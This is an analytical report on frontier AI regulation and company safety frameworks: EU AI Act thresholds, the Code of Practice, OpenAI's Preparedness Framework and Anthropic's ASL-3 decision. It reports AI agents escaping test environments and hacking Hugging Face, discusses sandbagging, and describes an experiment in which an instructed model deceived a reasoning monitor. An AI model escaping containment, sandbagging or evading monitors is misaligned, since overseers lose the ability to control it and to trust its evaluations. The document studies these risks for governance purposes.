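In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code for these models, also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed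 work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In late July 2026, Article 51 still had the original threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as training runs grow, or it will also cover models that are no longer exceptional. If it is meant to identify models that could do serious harm, there is a case for leaving it alone or even lowering it, because better training methods let developers get more ability from the same compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations today is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023, when the threshold originated. The Act's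 definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first purpose, while its definition of systemic risk, which refers to public health and safety, gives some support to the second.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), uses both compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties, including publication of a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both conditions must be met, so a start-up with little revenue is exempt from those duties however large its model. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the work, but not to how much harm a model could do. The California test is much easier to apply than Annex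 XIII, because a company can find both numbers in its own records. However, it gives officials no power to cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the EU's class of models with systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce those risks. The Act doesn't specify a method, but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one out. Providers can sign up to the chapter as a way to show that they comply with the Act.

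Signatories run lightweight, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or a widening of user access. Before the model goes on the market, they carry out a full assessment, in which they identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

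The analysis must produce an estimate of the probability and severity of each risk. The Code allows this to be a verbal score such as "moderate", a risk matrix defined in words or in percentages and euros, or a probability distribution. A provider could therefore comply by using a matrix that has all the faults Cox described. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, which might rule out the worst matrices, but it does not rank the formats.

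Providers then compare the model with risk tiers they have defined in advance for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, and providers must define them in terms of model capabilities. They may add propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving users), risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, providers may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI has written its own tiers to meet these requirements.

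Suppose the company with the hacking model sets three cyber tiers. A model in the lowest tier can exploit known flaws with expert help. A model in the middle tier lets a novice break into a well-maintained corporate network, which the company measures as success on at least half of a set of practice networks. A model in the top tier can break into a hardened network alone. If the company's model is in the middle tier, the top tier meets the Code's requirement to include an unreached tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives it some time to prepare safeguards.

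Providers must therefore define each tier by capability and may also include risk, which they have to estimate anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, had described tiers that could classify systems by the harm they were expected to cause. The Code is closer to the proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, which makes capability the main trigger and gives risk estimates a supporting role. Anderljung was one of the Code's vice-chairs, so the resemblance is not independent support for the idea.

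The Code lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must decide beforehand, so they cannot quietly relax their standards when a launch is near. This constraint is real but fairly soft, because providers can update their frameworks as long as they record what they changed and why. A company under pressure could revise a tier before its next model is ready, though the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would receive the new version within five business days.

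### Safety margins and the decision to proceed

A provider must also leave a safety margin between the measured result and the limit. The Code lists three kinds of uncertainty for this margin to cover. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users connect it to better tools. The tests may understate what the model can do, since the testers may not have drawn out its full ability and similar assessments may have been wrong before. Safeguards may fail if attackers get around them or somebody switches them off.

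The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. In the example, a model reaches the middle tier when it succeeds on 50 per cent of the practice networks. If better instructions and tools have typically added 10 percentage points to earlier results, and the company expects another 5 points from improvements after release, it might apply the middle tier's safeguards at 35 per cent. A model that scored 38 per cent would then get those safeguards without having reached the tier in testing. A margin calculated this way works only for errors that the company has seen before and can roughly estimate. It offers little protection against a new training method that doubles the score.

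Providers apply the tiers and margins to each risk and judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. They may proceed with development, release or use only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This is an all-of rule for approval, so a very low risk of manipulation cannot make up for an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. If a model fails this test, or the provider can foresee that it soon will, the provider must take measures before going further. It may have to keep the model off the market, restrict or recall it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

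At this stage, signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they release the model. Options include giving vetted users access first or withholding the weights.

The provider then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. It must say how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also give detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and set out foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. Because the report lists those conditions, which a risk score alone would not, a regulator can later ask whether they have occurred.

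### What is missing in practice

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found several gaps between these requirements and what companies do. Its lead author, Marta Ziosi, helped write the rules as another vice-chair of the Code.

One gap is that companies often apply their capability thresholds without safety margins, so they make no allowance for weak tests, failing safeguards or unexpected improvements. Companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Some stop development or release, while others use thresholds to mark a series of levels, each with its own safeguards. An outsider who learns that two models have crossed a "high" threshold cannot tell whether the two companies will respond in the same way.

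Ziosi and colleagues also object that capability thresholds leave out attackers and defences. They argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because the company has not tied those safeguards to a particular route to harm. Capability is also a poor measure of some risks. For instance, a test of what a model can do may reveal little about whether it will discriminate against job applicants.

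Companies' treatment of overall risk is even less developed. They mostly judge one risk at a time and do not say how they would add the risks up. Suppose a company accepts a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four compulsory risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 3.9 per cent. Somebody has to decide whether that total is acceptable, but a simple sum may mean little because stolen money, deaths and violations of rights have no common unit.

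Established risk management includes a compensatory rule called "globally at least equivalent", under which an increase in one risk can be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. The Code appears to exclude this rule. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. The Code's wording suggests that it should, at least for companies that have signed the Code, since they have to show that each risk is acceptable. The Code does not settle what to do when every risk is acceptable but the total looks too high.

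Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. Far less is known about how they decide to do this than about how they decide on public releases, and some researchers suspect that they may have almost no formal process for it. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed published work and did not inspect companies, and their list of problems is meant to be illustrative, so their review is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how many companies have them.

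### How much testing a regulator can require

More testing would reduce some of these uncertainties, but EU law limits what the Commission can demand. Its measures must be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what this means for tests of AI models. Both lead authors work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

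A test is suitable if it gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging this. The test should be realistic, with the noise and missing information of a real attack. It should be sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, which it cannot do if every model passes or every model fails. It should also be specific to the risk and rigorous in its method. A test can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the article leaves the minimum to case-by-case judgement.

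Necessity brings in burden, which includes money, staff time, computing power and interference with the provider's business. A test is necessary, in the legal sense, if no other test gives at least as much information for less burden. An invented example shows how this works, with a minimum of 20 points of information:

| Test | Burden in staff days | Information out of 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
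| Short quiz | 1 | 10 | Unsuitable, because it gives too little information |
| Guided exercise | 5 | 35 | Suitable and necessary |
| Long written exam | 20 | 30 | Not necessary, because the guided exercise gives more for less |
| Realistic exercise | 30 | 70 | Suitable and necessary |
| Large realistic exercise | 120 | 80 | Suitable and necessary |

The three remaining tests form a Pareto frontier: for each one, getting more information would mean accepting a greater burden. Choosing any other test is wasteful, but the frontier does not show which of the three to choose.

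The regulator settles that by balancing, which means asking whether a test's burden is clearly out of proportion to its benefit for this model and this provider. In the example, the large exercise adds 10 points of information for 90 more days of work. That could be worthwhile for a model close to a dangerous tier but excessive for one that struggles with basic programming. Relevant factors include the current estimate of the model's risk, the confidence in that estimate, the provider's size and how it plans to release the model. A provider cannot count every constraint in its favour, because it may have brought some on itself.

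Real tests have no single information score, because one may be more realistic and another more reliable. Mougan and colleagues accept that somebody must then judge which difference matters for the risk being assessed. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What the model has to do | Information | Burden |
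|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit planted flaws after testers point it to the relevant code | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to an expert's | Shows degrees of ability and where the model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Very realistic, with the strongest statistical support | Apparently the highest |

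CyberGym's statistical advantage comes from its large number of tasks. If a model succeeds on half of 40 independent tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift the result, is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 1.6 points. But each extra task takes computing time.

According to Mougan and colleagues, each of the three methods provides a level of information that neither of the others can match with less burden. The necessity test therefore eliminates none of them, and the choice depends on balancing information against burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move on to BountyBench or CyberGym only if it saw signs of higher risk. The Code's lighter tests during development follow the same pattern of successive filters.

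The comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure costs. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the article, also helped create HonestCyberEval. All three tests leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. The article is most convincing as an account of the questions a regulator should ask, and it lists how to measure information and burden among the open research problems.

### Why failing an easy test is informative

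HonestCyberEval can serve as a first filter because testers point the model to the relevant code, which makes the task easier than a real attack. A model that still cannot exploit the flaw is unlikely to find one alone in a large program, though one that succeeds may have needed the hint.

Probabilities make the difference clear. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could carry out the real attack. A capable model would pass the easy test 98 per cent of the time, and a model without the ability would still pass 60 per cent of the time because of the hints. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

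chance of real ability after a fail = (0.20 × 0.02) ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 1%

chance of real ability after a pass = (0.20 × 0.98) ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 29%

Failing an easy test cuts the chance that a model has the ability from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, while passing raises it only to 29 per cent. With a hard test, a pass is more informative than a fail. If capable models pass it half the time and others only 2 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance from 20 per cent to 86 per cent, while a fail lowers it only to 11 per cent. Testers should therefore start with an easy test if they want to rule out an ability with little effort, and use a hard one if they want to confirm it.

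The argument depends on capable models almost never failing the easy test. They might fail if testers gave them poor instructions, or if they were sandbagging, meaning performing worse in the test than in real use. If capable models failed 20 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, a model that failed would have an 11 per cent chance of being capable, not 1 per cent. Mougan and colleagues ask for a convincing and unambiguous failure, which would exclude a model that nearly passed but not one that was hiding its ability.

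An easy test also stops being useful once all of a provider's models pass it, because it no longer screens any out and the provider has to go straight to the more expensive tests.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, explains that the Commission can demand information, get access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

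Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can order a provider to give access to the model's weights, its source code or anything else that the provider's own employees can use. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests on its behalf and require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. These powers affect the quality of the evidence because outside testers with only ordinary user access may fail to draw out a model's full ability. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law.

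Signing the Code does not protect a provider from any of this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only official European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A provider can therefore follow the Code and still have to defend its judgement that a risk was acceptable.

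The first cases may test how far the rules reach. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened any investigations.

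The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers such research. Under the Code, signatories should judge risks acceptable before they proceed with development as well as release. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission could not enforce that requirement during them.

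## OpenAI's five criteria for which risks to track

The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must consider, but companies also make their own lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most capable models, sets five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk that fails even one criterion does not get the full set of tests and safeguards.

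OpenAI applies the criteria to areas of capability, such as biology or hacking, before it tests any particular model. The criteria come from the second version of its policy, issued in April 2025. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised a revision in its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still using the version 2 thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

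### What each criterion requires

A risk counts as plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. The criterion sets no minimum probability. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI has, or can build, tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

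OpenAI counts a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

A risk is net new if, without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale, for the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. A fixed date like this avoids "risk creep", but OpenAI may still relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

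A risk meets the last criterion if either people feel the harm immediately or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A harm that builds up slowly enough for governments to respond would probably not meet it.

OpenAI's threat models and tests suggest how well the risks from biological weapons and long-range autonomy would meet each criterion, though OpenAI does not publish a verdict on each one. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

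| Criterion | Biological weapons | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met. A model could help a novice to make a known pathogen. | Probably met. A model could plan and carry out a cyberattack alone. |
| Measurable | Met. Tests cover each stage of making a weapon, from the idea to its release. | Apparently not met. OpenAI considers its threat models too immature. |
| Severe | Met. A new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. | Probably met, if the attack hit critical infrastructure. |
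| Net new | Met. Novices could not get equivalent help from the tools of 2021. | Probably met. No tool in 2021 could plan and adapt a whole attack. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. | Depends on the attack. A power cut does harm at once, but a bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment. |
| Result | Tracked Category | Research Category |

OpenAI divides risks into Tracked Categories and Research Categories, and its duties for the two are very different. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable). The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication (a model surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological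 weapons.

| | Tracked Categories | Research Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before every release that the policy covers | No fixed schedule, though OpenAI reviews the latest findings periodically |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Compulsory once a model crosses a threshold | A "potential response" for each category |
| Publication | Test results for major releases | Summaries where feasible |

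### Severe risks that are hard to measure

A good argument for insisting on measurement is that a threshold can trigger safeguards only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. A promise to act on an untestable risk would be hard to enforce. For its Tracked Categories, OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one for a set of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. The threshold is 31 per cent, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. An outsider who sees the results can check whether a model reached it.

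Even so, the virology test measures only a proxy. OpenAI uses it because it hypothesises that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices who want to make a weapon. The company accepts that further studies in real laboratories could change its conclusions. Two of OpenAI's four tests at this level may also have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Measurability is therefore a matter of degree, but a rule that requires a risk to meet all the criteria needs a yes or no on each.

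A more serious problem is that measurability depends on the state of testing, not on how dangerous a risk is. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved from the main list to the Research Categories in version 2, although a nuclear attack could easily exceed its cut-off for severe harm. OpenAI argued that much of the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as how hard it is to get fissile material. Those barriers are a good reason to think the risk is less likely, but the secrecy only makes it harder to assess. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

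*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, raises the related objection that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether or when it will test for the Research Categories at all. It also points out that the company promises to publish results only for the Tracked Categories. The lack of a clear commitment to test could weaken protection within the Tracked Categories too. For large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. But the wording doesn't make clear whether this requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy. If so, whether the safeguards are compulsory depends on an ability that OpenAI has not committed to measuring.

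The Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026 resembled this risk, since nobody had told the model to attack that company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident shows the danger of waiting for good measurements before requiring protection, but it does not show that the category was to blame, because a company can also misjudge a model on a Tracked risk.

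Measurement has also improved since April 2025. In one cyber assessment of Astra, OpenAI gave the model a hardened web browser to attack and barred the supervising experts from offering ideas. The model produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. Such a test comes close to measuring long-range autonomy, at least in hacking, so the case for tracking that ability in full is stronger than when OpenAI wrote the list.

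Unlike nuclear weapons, persuasion is no longer on either list. The first version of the policy tracked it, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025, saying that it does not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers call for solutions across society. The company now relies on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI. The old policy had a Critical threshold for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to dismiss as a minor harm. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supports removing persuasion, despite some concern about manipulation and deception.

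### The provision for sandbagging

Sandbagging fits the five criteria even less well than long-range autonomy does. Underperforming on a test harms nobody in itself, but it can lead a developer to miss some other ability and release the model without the right safeguards. OpenAI uses some of its Research Categories for abilities like this, which may cause no direct harm but could undermine protection against the Tracked risks.

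OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. It already calculates something similar for refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, compared with the experts' 80 per cent. When testers counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent and passed the threshold.

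This works because testers can see a refusal. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and if testers counted every mistake as deliberate, every model would score 100 per cent on every test. To set a useful upper bound, testers therefore need some idea of how many mistakes are deliberate.

OpenAI has tested how well it can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Its researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

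Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence of what it can do, not of what it tends to do. OpenAI ran this test and published the results, which partly addresses the complaint that it might never test its Research Categories, but the policy required it to do neither.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a simpler gap in version 2. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw that ability out. The critique argues that the purpose of such a test is to establish an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer to its results. Like the EU Code's safety margin, a buffer would help less with sandbagging, where the model controls the size of the error.

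### Why the thresholds use "or"

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each risk on its Tracked list. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it wrote version 2, so it committed to halting further development of any model that reached Critical until it had.

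At this stage, meeting any one of several conditions is mostly enough, instead of having to meet all of them. A model can reach the High cyber threshold by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these with "including", so other ways of making attacks easier to scale up might also count.

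OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that either of two abilities is enough for a model to reach Critical. The first is developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.) The second is devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

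Suppose the hacking model from the earlier example finds and exploits new flaws very well but cannot complete a long attack. It still reaches High because one ability is enough. If OpenAI had joined the conditions with "and", the model would need no extra safeguards, even though a criminal group could buy its exploits and run the rest of the attack itself. Astra's Critical rating was likewise based largely on working exploits against a browser and an operating system.

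Each condition combines several demands, so the "or" does not make the thresholds low. A model could write excellent exploits for many hardened systems and still miss the zero-day condition if it needed an occasional hint from an expert. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the Critical cyber threshold as extremely high. It also raises a concern about the word "automating" in the High threshold, since a model might give human hackers an enormous boost long before it could replace them.

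OpenAI would also apply its Critical threshold for biology in either of two cases. The model could help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. The only condition for High is that the model gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats. The critique points out that "meaningful" could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

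For AI self-improvement, the "or" instead joins two signs of the same development. A model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. If testers miss the first, they can still detect the development from the second, but by then the company would already have spent months developing models at a pace it considers dangerous.

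Switching from "all" to "or" is reasonable. A company has a limited number of experts, so it needs a demanding test for what they work on, and once they are watching a serious danger, it should respond to any good sign of it. But an any-of threshold cannot correct a mistake at the earlier stage, because a risk that fails one of the five criteria never gets a threshold. People also use judgment in applying the thresholds. Staff run automated tests first, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper studies before it weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

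### A lower cut-off for legal purposes

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
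|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with laws and the EU Code |
| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
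| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Models | Those with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, including some that only staff use | Those that the laws cover, partly on the basis of compute, and mainly once OpenAI has released them |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the newer cut-off is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. A cyberattack on a water system that killed 80 people, or a single bank intrusion that cost $5 billion, would count as severe under the legal document but fall far below the older one's cut-off.

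The older definition is broader in one respect, because it does not say the harm must come from a single incident. A thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $300 million each would add up to $300 billion, which is arguably enough for the Preparedness Framework, though no single attack would reach $1 billion. OpenAI presents the 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of what its legal definition includes, so it could still choose to count such a series of attacks.

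The lower cut-off widens the range of harms that OpenAI counts as severe, but it has not moved the main points at which a model changes level. If OpenAI set its capability thresholds by working backwards from harm, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose, a much lower limit on harm would usually lead to a lower threshold. Instead, the second cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework largely repeats the High threshold, adding only that the model substantially helps small organisations, and the third tier repeats Critical almost word for word. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons do the same. A model below the second tier might already be able to contribute to an attack that killed 80 people.

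The legal setting has more influence on which kinds of risk appear. Under its own policy, OpenAI can leave a risk off the main list because there is no good test for it. The EU Code requires signatories to consider manipulation and loss of control whether or not good tests exist, so the newer document includes both. Several of the Research Categories reappear there under loss of control. OpenAI's example of the lowest tier is a model that may subtly underperform on a test when told to. In the middle tier, a model can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of evaluation. In the top tier, it outperforms leading experts, works alone for long periods and can gather resources while people try to stop it.

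Some of the risks OpenAI includes are still hard to measure. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of loss of control, but describes its tiers for that risk as exploratory, except those concerning self-improvement. It is still developing a way to assess manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The public document gives no tiers for manipulation, although the EU Code requires them for each of its four compulsory risks. The full version that OpenAI keeps for regulators may contain some.

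## Release decisions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A capability threshold is easy to apply when every test result falls on the same side of it. In several cases since 2025, test results have conflicted on whether a model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by adding safeguards before they knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

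The system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025, distinguishes two types of test. Testers use a rule-out test to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model scores badly enough, they can be confident that it lacks the ability. They use a rule-in test to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which requires it to succeed consistently on harder tasks. Rule-in tests typically involve trials with human participants and take far more work. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

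Many test results neither show that a model has a dangerous ability nor rule it out. In the earlier example of the hacking model, testers started with a 20 per cent chance that it could carry out a real attack and lowered this to 11 per cent after it failed a hard test, which is still too high to rule the ability out. Whether the company can release the model without safeguards then depends on where its policy places the burden of proof. It can if the policy requires safeguards only once somebody has shown that the ability is present, but not if the policy requires them until the company has ruled the ability out.

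There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which controls the model, pays for most of the tests and profits from the release. The potential harm is also usually much larger than the cost of a precaution. Suppose safeguards would cost £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if the model had the dangerous ability. They are worth the money if the chance of that is above 1 per cent, so a company that waited until it was 90 per cent sure would wait far too long. If the safeguards cost £500 million, the break-even point would be 50 per cent. The argument for precaution is therefore strongest when the harm is catastrophic and the safeguards are fairly cheap.

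A capable model can fail a test for a dangerous capability because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or was given poor instructions, so a failure does not always rule the capability out. A pass does not always confirm the capability either, because the model may have seen the answers during training.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. The version in force in May 2025 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and every earlier model had needed only ASL-2. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against the tools available in 2023.

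Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy, the stricter standard applies unless Anthropic has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. The company concentrated on biological weapons and ran seven kinds of test for ASL-3.

| Test | Bar | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | Acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control group's score or less, significant extra risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
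| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help | None, because the experts wrote a report instead | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors remained |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task and 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | Above the bar, like the previous model |
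| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 of the 33 |
| Evading safety checks on DNA orders | Complete success in at least one case | No complete success |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

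The ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. This was sensible with groups so small. If one participant in the control group had scored 24 to 30 points lower, the group would have averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, and the ratio would have been about 2.9. With a control score of 25 per cent, even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper bar of 5, which would have shown that the ability was present. Anthropic also had an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

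The other results conflicted. Opus 4 was above the rule-in bar on one virology task but far below the bar on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than its predecessor. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people had to grade the answers by hand. The image questions were no longer useful either, because the previous model had also beaten the experts on them. Anthropic made an overall judgement rather than using an any-of or all-of rule. An any-of rule would have treated Opus 4 as dangerous because of the one virology task, and an all-of rule would have cleared it.

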